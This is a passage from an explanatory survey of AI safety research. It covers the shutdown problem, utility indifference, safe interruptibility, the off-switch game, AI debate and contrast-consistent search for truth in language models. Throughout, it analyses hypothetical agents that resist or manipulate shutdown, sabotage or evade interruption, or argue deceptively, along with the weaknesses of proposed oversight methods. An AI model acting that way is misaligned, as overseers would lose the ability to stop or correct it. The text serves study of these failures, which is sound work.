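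The neglect of shutdown needed a separate repair. In one run, the agent could have prevented electric car production from being disabled at step ten by giving up one petrol car, but it didn't. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 for any state in which an agent with the shutdown goal could no longer do minimally well. With the penalty, the agent gave up the car, and when it built a second assembly line, it chose one that it could stop. However, the penalty is part of the normal goal, so the agent maximises Holtman's revised version of that goal rather than the original.

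The penalty also protects only what the shutdown goal measures. That goal counts finished petrol cars, so the agent has no reason to ensure that a subagent building only petrol engines can be stopped. For such cases, Holtman assumes that advanced agents will generally want to keep control of their subagents. This may well be true of many agents, but it is the fourth desideratum, and he has not derived it.

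Another problem was that the compensation formula subtracts the value of the shutdown goal, which rewards the agent for making that value look low. Holtman found that his agent would build a device to sabotage any agent running on the shutdown goal alone. The device would never actually go off, but building it would lower the figure that the formula subtracts. He redesigned the calculation so that no device could distinguish between the two agents.

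### Is the switching problem solved?

In an online discussion, Holtman has since complained that the 2015 paper started a myth that corrigibility is extremely hard. He later argued that Soares and colleagues used a conditional probability where they needed a causal counterfactual. He is right that they proved only that one particular design fails.

MIRI still describes the problem as hard and reports that nobody at its workshops came up with a really good idea. One clever scheme after another turned out to be equivalent to an agent that believes nobody can press the button. Such an agent would terrify its user into pressing the button after every setback, because setbacks would then seem impossible to it.

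A commenter replied that the narrow problem, switching an agent between two goals without giving it a reason to control the switch, is fully solved. In his example, Bob is walking through London to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10 to make up for the 10 minutes he loses. Bob therefore gains nothing by pressing the button or by keeping Alice away from it.

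The commenter seems to be right on this narrow point. If traffic delays Bob, the payment takes the delay into account, so he can't escape a setback by getting Alice to press the button. MIRI's story about the terrified user fits the 2015 formula but not this one. However, the commenter also says that Bob won't spend even a second on a route that passes near both places, so he doesn't prepare for the cathedral, just as the 2015 agent didn't prepare for shutdown.

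### What the human knows

The five desiderata say nothing about whether the person at the button has the information to use it well. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new window when the user does. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- It shuts down whenever the human asks.
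- It ensures that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse.
- It is cautious, so that shutting it down never leaves the human worse off than a neutral level. An agent can't escape shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent benefits the human on average, or at least does no harm. An indifferent agent has no incentive to manipulate the shutdown request, but it also has none to keep the human properly informed. Carey and Everitt can prove that causal indifference produces a shutdown instructable agent only by assuming, among other things, that indifference already keeps the human vigilant. Ordinary utility indifference needs the further assumption that the agent can still obey a shutdown request regardless of its earlier actions, and even then it guarantees only a weaker version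 of shutdown instructability.

The repairs compare as follows on the original desiderata, assuming the normal goal doesn't incidentally reward having the button pressed or blocked.

| Repair | Shuts down (1) | No incentive to prevent or cause a press (2, 3) | Stoppable subagents (4) | Otherwise maximises the normal goal (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation calculated at the press, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
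| Causal indifference | Yes, if ignoring a press costs enough | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Not strictly: it gives up some normal utility to prepare |
| Holtman's agent | Yes | Yes | Partly by assumption | Yes, with a penalty added to the goal |

Double indifference protects the second and third desiderata against tampering with the estimates and does nothing for the fourth.

Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that abandons indifference and maximises reward subject to the three conditions. It works by construction, but it relocates the difficulty, because vigilance and caution are defined by what is good for the human and the algorithm therefore needs the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that designers who had that function could simply tell the agent to maximise it.

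### Indifference and sensible bets

A proof posted online after the 2015 paper shows that some of the remaining problems are unavoidable. The proof concerns two conditions. Under *sane pure bets*, if two actions give the same chance that someone presses the button, the agent takes the one with the higher expected normal utility. Under *weak indifference*, if one action does better than another both when someone presses the button and when no one does, the agent takes it, regardless of how it affects the chance of a press.

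The original story is about a war between two countries, but its numbers also work for a button. The agent can obstruct the button or provoke someone into pressing it, and it can bet on either outcome. A winning bet pays 1, and betting on the more likely outcome carries a fee of 0.1.

| Action | Chance of a press | Payoff if pressed | Payoff if not pressed | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
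| Obstruct, bet on no press | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Obstruct, bet on a press | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Provoke, bet on a press | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Provoke, bet on no press | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The sane pure bets condition requires the agent to prefer the first action to the second and the third to the fourth. Weak indifference requires it to prefer the second to the third and the fourth to the first. These preferences form a cycle, so no agent with consistent preferences can satisfy both conditions. The 2015 agent considers only the payoffs without a press, so it provokes a press, bets that there won't be one, and loses nine times out of ten.

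The shutdown problem may still be solvable, because a good agent might break one of the two conditions in a limited and harmless way. It also isn't obvious that we should want both conditions. One reader imagined an AI that could raise human intelligence either through careful studies or with a virus that also made people love the AI. If a press of the shutdown button is equally unlikely either way and the virus works faster, the "sane pure bets" condition favours the virus.

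### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley's three theorems cover a wider class of agents than expected utility maximisers. The first shows that an agent meeting six conditions will reliably try to prevent a press of its button if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the button pressed. The second shows that such preferences are hard to avoid. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a life of the same length. If it ranks all its options consistently, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairings of a short life with a long one. The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice early on to manipulate the button later.

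Armstrong's agents escape because their preference between two prospects can depend on what else is available, which violates one of the conditions. Thornley sees some promise in this but cites the failures that Soares and colleagues found. In 2024 he was exploring a different escape, giving up *completeness*, the condition that an agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them.

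An agent with incomplete preferences can have a gap instead. If it were exactly indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long one with two, adding a fourth fact to the short life would make it prefer the short life. With a gap, it would still have no preference. The agent could therefore prefer more facts in lives of equal length and have no preference in any of the 36 mixed pairings, so changing the chance of a press would never get it anything it preferred. That addresses the second and third desiderata. The fourth is separate, because Thornley's notion of a shutdownable agent, unlike corrigibility, doesn't require the agent to pass the property on to the subagents it creates.

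## Which other proposals moved the difficulty instead of removing it?

In 2016, a year after the shutdown problem was formally stated, researchers published two other ways to keep an agent from resisting its off switch. One changes how the agent learns, and the other makes it unsure of its goal. A third proposal, debate between AI systems, addresses the separate problem of how people can supervise answers they can't check themselves. All three rest on proofs, and critics have mostly attacked the proofs' assumptions.

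### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a robot that learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. This lowers the average reward for a trip to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners wanted the boxes brought in. Similarly, a robot that learns from having its emergency button pressed might learn to disable the button.

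Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard rules, keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of what action $a$ is worth in situation $s$. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation, whether or not the robot takes it, while Sarsa uses the action the robot takes.

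Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a forced action, which overrides the robot's choice but which the robot learns from as if it had chosen it. Once outside, the robot can carry a box (worth 1) or go back in empty-handed (worth 0). Leaving aside discounting and anything after the trip, Q-learning values going outside at 1, the better of the two outcomes, however often humans force the robot back in. Sarsa averages over what happened, so if the robot is forced back half the time, it values going outside at 0.5 and prefers to sort boxes for 0.6. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a Q-learning agent ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, and that a Sarsa agent may not. Sarsa needs only a small repair, which is to use an action the robot would have chosen itself in the update instead of the forced one.

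Q-learning is safe here only because the interruption changes the robot's action and not the result of that action. Suppose instead that the robot chooses to carry a box and a human picks the robot up halfway. Its record then shows "carry a box" with a reward of 0, and Q-learning also averages the action down to 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong rule this out by making interruptions part of the agent and not of its environment, so the agent's estimates don't represent interruptions. The same is true of an idealised agent they discuss, which considers every computable deterministic environment, because its models predict what will follow from each action, whereas the button changes the action.

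An agent that took interruptions into account could have a reason to avoid them. In another of their examples, an agent can earn 1 per step in a place where its operators can interrupt it, or 0.9 per step in a place where they can't. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, the first place is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if interruptions take effect at least half the time. The second place is always worth 1.8, so in that case an agent that maximises its actual reward stays where its operators can't interrupt it. A system clever enough to plan around its operators would presumably have a model of itself and of the button, but safe interruptibility assumes that the agent has no such model.

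The proof also requires a correct reward function and a slightly unreliable button. Constant interruption would keep the agent from exploring, so a press must sometimes have no effect, though less often over time. In the schedule used for the idealised agent, the chance that a press fails at step $t$ is $1/\log(t+1)$, which is still about 7% after a million steps.

Little of this appeared in press coverage. TechRadar's *Don't panic* described a "kill switch" that would let operators turn off superintelligent systems "no matter how big their egos get". The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over* reported a way of ensuring that humans "will always stay in charge of machines". MIRI (2016), one of Armstrong's affiliations, was more measured, calling the paper "a new angle of attack on the problem of corrigibility".

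The journalists' coverage had some basis, since Orseau and Armstrong mention the worry that a superintelligent agent might resist shutdown and offer their idealised agent as a counter-example. But nobody could run that agent on a real computer, and it ignores interruptions for the same reason as the warehouse robot. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly without learning values, can be made safe in this sense. Scheduled interruptions, such as every night at 2 a.m., may need "a completely different solution", because the agent should prepare for them. Researchers have since extended the work to groups of agents that learn together, which is a different problem from handling agents that can foresee their own interruption.

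### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) took nearly the opposite approach. Its robot takes the off switch into account and treats a press as information. The robot's objective is to maximise a human's utility, but it is uncertain what the human wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to stop it.

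Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a reliable human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore has a positive reason to leave the switch alone, whereas utility indifference only removed its reason to touch it. This positive reason depends on the press reflecting what the human wants. If the switch were instead triggered at random half the time, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

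The incentive shrinks when the human makes mistakes and the robot is sure of itself.

| The robot's belief about the action | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for a reliable human | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.6, −20 with probability 0.4 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| +10 for certain | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The unsure robot still gains by waiting for a fallible human. The robot that is certain the action is worth +10 expects to lose 1 by waiting, so it bypasses the switch. If the action is really worth −20, the human would probably have stopped it, but never gets the chance. With these payoffs, even a robot that isn't completely certain stops waiting once it puts the probability of +10 above 18/19, or about 95%.

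Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that a robot certain of the human's preferences will defer only to a perfectly rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the human sends the robot information about her preferences. Sometimes the robot ought to ignore the human, as when a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it then can't tell which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their model is limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself.

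Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, disputes the assumption that the robot is unsure about the right things. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows. In Carey's example, a robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. The human knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, while the robot considers them equally likely. But in one case in ten, the programmers have made a sign error and the robot calculates $2 + 52\theta$.

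The faulty robot calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risk whatever the human advises. In 5% of all cases the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, and the human loses 50. This lowers her average payoff by 2.5. No other case can give her more than 2, so she can expect a loss overall. A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the robot treats it as further advice about $\theta$. The robot is uncertain, as the off-switch game recommends, but only about $\theta$, not about the formula.

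Carey then has the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction. The human can now recommend the safe option and order a shutdown if the robot chooses otherwise, which gives her an average reward of 0.9. But when Carey adds a route around the place where the instruction works, the faulty robot takes it. Adding a compensating reward modelled on utility indifference leaves a known weakness, because the robot still takes the detour if it brings even a small gain.

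To catch such errors, Milli and colleagues had proposed that a robot obey every order for a trial period and check whether its model predicts those orders. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying. Carey replies with a robot whose code treats a good action and a bad one as the same, so its predictions look perfect. After the trial, it performs the bad action every time.

His broader complaint is that people want a shutdown button for when everything else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on error-free code for the robot's beliefs, rewards and list of possible actions. He would prefer a small, rigorously checked module that can override the rest of the system, and a robot with a slight incentive to keep the module. He thought such a system was feasible but did not design one.

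*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops a different assumption, that the human knows everything the robot knows. In its example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant can see whether the available code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

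| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human doesn't know which code it has found. She does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an overall average of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and checks with her only about modern code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even though the human is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her goal exactly, under the best policy the assistant sometimes acts without asking her.

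Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks before running code when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, it runs one type of code without asking. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the human loses some control, and Garber and colleagues caution that a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. They also prove that if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, there is an optimal policy in which it always defers. Limited communication doesn't guarantee this and can even make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues assume that asking doesn't reduce the payoff, that the game has one round and that the human is rational, and they don't know how often their examples resemble real situations.

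### Debate and obfuscated arguments

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question while a human judges which one has given the most true and useful information. The debaters can keep narrowing the dispute. For example, one system might submit a large change to a program, and the other might claim that a function returns a wrong value. After a few exchanges, they might disagree only about which version of a software library is installed, which the judge can check without reading the rest. The paper proved that a judge with little computing power can in principle settle much harder problems this way, but the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

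In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems but found one they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

The standard example uses a very large number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one assertion is false but not which. When it challenges a range, its opponent divides that range into ten smaller ones and makes the same assertion about each. If one assertion in ten is false at each of six levels, an honest debater who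 guesses will find the error in one debate in a million.

A reply published in 2024 abandoned the narrowing and required debaters to write out the whole argument, which gives up much of what made debate attractive. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) kept the narrowing and changed the rules. A *prover* breaks the claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* only has to give each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error.

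In the simplest case, one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will most likely pick a true one, so it can show an error of only 0.1, and after another round played the same way, an error of at most 0.01. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, and the prover gains almost nothing from an argument in which neither side can find it.

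This makes life harder for an honest prover, because the estimator can spread small doubts over a correct argument as well. To guarantee that honesty wins, Brown-Cohen and colleagues need *stability*. Suppose that each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so the argument is stable with $\rho = 4$. A proof with 100 necessary steps is much less stable, with $\rho = 100$, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to certain failure if no two steps fail together. The estimator could reject the conclusion of a correct proof while being wrong by only 1% about any single step.

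Stability matters for usefulness, not safety. A prover with only unstable arguments loses even when it is right, but an honest estimator can still beat a false argument. According to a version of the paper dated July 2026, the main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error that came from how the preprint defined stability. Three co-authors found and repaired the error.

The method also requires a good enough estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that one exists and needs not too much more computation than the prover. But their procedure for constructing it "cannot be run", because every step requires the true answers, so training would have to find it by other means. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. A human still has to judge the last small claim in every debate correctly,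 and the paper lists systematic human errors among the problems left to solve.

### A test for relocation

A proposal has moved a difficulty instead of removing it if supplying what it assumes is as hard as solving the original problem. Utility indifference, for example, assumes a goal that defines safe shutdown, and nobody has written such a goal.

Whether a proposal removed the difficulty or only moved it can depend on which problem counts as the original one. An engineer can make a warehouse robot safely interruptible with software that overrides its choices and feeds the results back as if they came from its own choices. If a system can foresee what its operators will do, the engineer would have to keep it from reasoning about interruptions at all, which looks about as hard as the shutdown problem. Orseau and Armstrong's "Safely Interruptible Agents" solved the problem for the warehouse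 robot, but newspapers credited it with solving the shutdown problem.

The off-switch game assumes that the robot's range of possible goals includes the right one and that its code handles the range correctly. A range is easier to supply than the exact goal, so this is an advance over telling a robot what to maximise. It is much weaker as a safeguard against programming errors, because it assumes that the programmers haven't made serious ones. With Carey's module, programmers would have less to get right, but they would still have to design a robot with an incentive to keep the module.

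Debate makes human judgement easier, since checking one library version is much easier than checking a whole program. Stability is probably common in empirical science and law, where conclusions rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proofs that a computer can verify. Their theorem does little to answer the open question of whether training can find the estimator.

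Moving the difficulty is progress if failing to meet the new requirement does less damage than failing to meet the old one, even when the new one is no easier to meet. With a competent estimator, a prover that has no stable argument loses the debate, so people reject a true answer instead of accepting a false one. The prover's average reward also falls below a known threshold, so the developers can tell that training hasn't worked. By contrast, Carey's robot with the sign error may give no warning until someone tells it to shut down and it keeps running.

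## What did the unsupervised search for a truth direction find?

Debate still needs a human who can judge the last small claim. Another approach is to examine a language model's activations, which may show whether it represents a statement as true even when its answer is false. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is an attempt to find this information without using any correct answers.

### Why do without labels?

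*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model can give a false answer to a question it is able to get right. A model that learns to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one that learns from human ratings may give answers that only look right to the raters. Burns and colleagues argue that larger models alone probably won't fix this, because the problem is what developers train models to do, not what the models are able to do. They also imagine an AI trained to play Diplomacy, a game in which players gain by lying to each other. Its messages would be unreliable evidence of its plans, but its activations might still differ when it lied.

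One remedy is to train a linear probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. But such a probe could learn to detect whether a statement is true, or only whether people would think it true. Both fit the labels equally well if the labels are correct, but they give different answers about statements that people misjudge, which is where a probe would be most useful. Christiano, Cotra and Xu had described the general problem in a 2021 report and named it *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). They treated it as a theoretical problem about the worst case, whereas Burns and colleagues wanted to make progress on it with existing models.

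Farquhar and colleagues point out another weakness of labels, which are supposed to record what the model knows. The people who write them can easily record what they themselves know instead, or guess wrongly what the model knows. A method that needs no labels would avoid this problem.

### How CCS works

The method starts with *contrast pairs*. The researchers write out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" ($x^+$) and once by "No" ($x^-$). One of the two texts is true and the other false, and nobody has to know which. For a film review, the two endings might be "positive" and "negative". The researchers feed both texts to the model and record the activations $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$, usually at the last token.

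The two sets of activations differ for an uninteresting reason, which is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". *Normalisation* is meant to remove this difference by subtracting the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for the "No" texts:

$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-.$$

Suppose one activation averages 5 over the "Yes" texts and 1 over the "No" texts. If it is 6 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0 for "Are cats mammals? No", subtracting the averages gives normalised values of 1 and −1. The original gap was 6, of which 4 came from the endings. The remaining 2 may be related to truth.

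Next comes a linear probe whose weighted sum passes through a function $\sigma$ that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b).$$

The result is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$ to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2.$$

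The first term is the consistency loss, which is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.8, "No" should have 0.2. The second term is the confidence loss, which is small only when the probe gives at least one of the two texts a probability near 0.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
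| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe trained only for consistency could get a perfect score by always giving 0.5, and one trained only for confidence could do so by always giving 0. The trained probe's answer to a question is "Yes" if the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ is above 0.5.

The last two rows of the table have the same loss, so the loss can't distinguish a probe that gets every question right from one that gets every question wrong. Burns and colleagues scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, then kept the higher accuracy, which uses one bit of information from the labels. They also describe a way to choose between the two without labels, in principle, by using statements joined with "and".

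### What the 2022 paper reported

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten existing datasets. The tasks included judging whether a review was positive, naming the topic of a text and choosing the right ending for a story. The researchers took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest) and phrased them in about nine different ways. For the main baseline, they asked the model the question directly and took the answer to which the model assigned the higher probability, after a calibration that made the two answers equally frequent. They used a probe trained with labels as the upper bound.

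| Model | Asking the model (calibrated) | CCS | Principal component | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

The averages leave out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The headline result was the 4-point gain over asking the model, but nearly two-thirds of that gain came from T5, and CCS did worse than the baseline on RoBERTa. CCS's results also varied about half as much as the baseline's between different phrasings of the same task.

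Another experiment came closer to the method's purpose. The researchers put wrongly answered questions before each real one to try to make the model imitate the mistakes. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. According to a footnote, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may simply have come from an unfamiliar kind of prompt. This weakens the evidence that the model was giving false answers while its activations still held the truth.

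Burns and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one task usually worked on others. Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets. Sometimes a single contrast pair was enough to find a good direction. They took this as evidence that models may have a single, easily found representation of truth that serves many tasks.

The paper calls its results an initial step and a proof of concept. Among its limitations, it lists that the authors had not tested CCS on a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no suitable test. Its central argument is bolder, holding that truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". In a companion post for alignment researchers, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns (2022)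 suggested that this approach might recover superhuman beliefs from a model. He hypothesised that a future model would have only a few truth-like features, so a little extra information would be enough to pick out the right one.

### Twenty truth directions

In the March 2023 post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) thought the research direction was promising but that people had often "got a bit carried away" with the results. He reran the method on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy.

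Part of what he found supported CCS. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each, so CCS was not just exploiting a different quirk in every dataset. But he also tried untrained probes with random weights, which averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Random probes can beat 50% because if one gets only 30% of the answers right, the researchers swap its "Yes" and "No" and record 70%. One CCS author agreed that random probes made a better baseline than 50%, but replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

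Roger then looked for more than one truth direction. He trained a CCS probe, then a second that could not use the first one's direction, then a third that could use neither of the first two directions, and so on up to 20. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%, and average accuracy was only slightly lower by the twentieth probe. If there are 20 good candidates, and mixtures of them are often good too, identifying the model's belief may take much more than a little extra information.

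The CCS author disagreed. He argued that if true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many different planes will pass between them, and 20 probes that sort statements in the same way are equivalent for his purposes. He also pointed to another of Roger's results, that CCS and probes trained with labels both fall to about 50% accuracy when the difference between the average activations of true and false statements is removed from the data as a single direction. To him this suggested that there was only one truth-like feature. However, a commenter showed that artificial data with two separate informative dimensions can behave in the same way, so the result may be a fact about linear algebra and not about language models. The CCS author's point about the clusters seems right to me, but neither side's geometry establishes what the clusters represent.

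Other results bear on whether the probes had learned anything like a probability of truth. On questions outside the training set, CCS probes often rated "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false. This sometimes made their loss higher than 0.2, the lowest loss a probe can get by giving every text the same number (0.4). Their answers were still mostly right, because the averaging step works even when one of the two numbers is very wrong. The CCS author considered accuracy much more important than loss. On GPT-J, adding a short remark such as "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much worse at the last layer, while probes trained with labels did not get much worse. CCS did better when it was applied eight layers earlier.

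### The loss function adds little

In May 2023 Scott Emmons drew attention to results in the CCS paper itself. Burns and colleagues had applied *principal component analysis* (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, to the differences $\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)$. They then answered each question according to which side of zero its difference fell on along that direction. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) summarise his point in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, this method was roughly 97–98% as effective as CCS, which suggests that much of CCS's performance came from the contrast pairs and rather little from the new loss.

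The CCS paper had presented the same comparison as good news, because it showed that truth was easy to find. Both readings are fair. But many readers had liked the idea of writing down the logical properties of truth and having a computer search for whatever had them. On these figures, that part of the method added about one percentage point.

PCA is not entirely blind to consistency, though. Let $u$ and $v$ be the scores of $\tilde\phi(x^+)$ and $\tilde\phi(x^-)$ along some direction. Normalisation makes both average zero, so

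$$\mathrm{Var}(u - v) = E[u^2] + E[v^2] - 2E[uv].$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term raises the total when the two scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. So subtracting one half of each contrast pair from the other already favours the kind of direction that the CCS loss was designed to find.

### Failures under negation

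In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS and Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 label-based method on Meta's LLaMA 30b. They report that the methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways". *Truth is Universal*, a later paper on lie detection, describes one such failure, in which classifiers trained on affirmative statements did not work on negated ones. Such a classifier might sort statements like "Paris is in France" correctly but fail on "Paris is not in France".

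That is a serious problem for a supposed truth detector, since anyone who can tell whether a statement is true can also tell whether its negation is true. Contrast pairs don't prevent the problem, because they enforce consistency between two answers to one question, not between a sentence and its negation. Labels don't automatically prevent it either.

Levinstein and Herrmann also objected on conceptual grounds that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has found truth. A well-informed but mistaken person can hold perfectly consistent opinions. Farquhar and colleagues proved a version of this objection.

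### Any yes-no property fits the loss

Take four questions and a property that has nothing to do with their answers, such as whether the question mentions an animal. Let $h$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now define a probe by

$$p(x^+) = h, \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h.$$

| Question | Right answer | $h$ | $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
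| Are whales fish? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe outputs "Yes" whenever the question mentions an animal. Its loss is zero, but it gets two of the four questions right, no better than guessing.

Nothing in this depends on animals. For any yes-no property $h$, the consistency loss is

$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 = (h - h)^2 = 0,$$

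and the confidence loss is $\min(h, 1-h)^2$, which is also 0 because either $h$ or $1-h$ is 0. The loss can't be negative, so zero is the best possible score. The probe's answer is the average of $h$ and $1 - (1-h)$, which is just $h$. Four questions can be divided into "Yes" and "No" in 16 ways, and for each of them some probe has zero loss. One of the 16 is the truth, and the loss gives no reason to prefer it.

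A real CCS probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because $\sigma$ only approaches them, so a second theorem covers probes with values in between. Suppose a probe gives the two halves of the whale question 0.9 and 0.2, so that its answer is "Yes". Replacing each number with one minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, and the answer becomes "No". The consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases. The confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because the original formula rewards probabilities near 0 and not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues make the formula symmetric, which gives both versions the same loss. Flipping a probe's answers to chosen questions can then turn it into a probe for any other property without changing this corrected loss.

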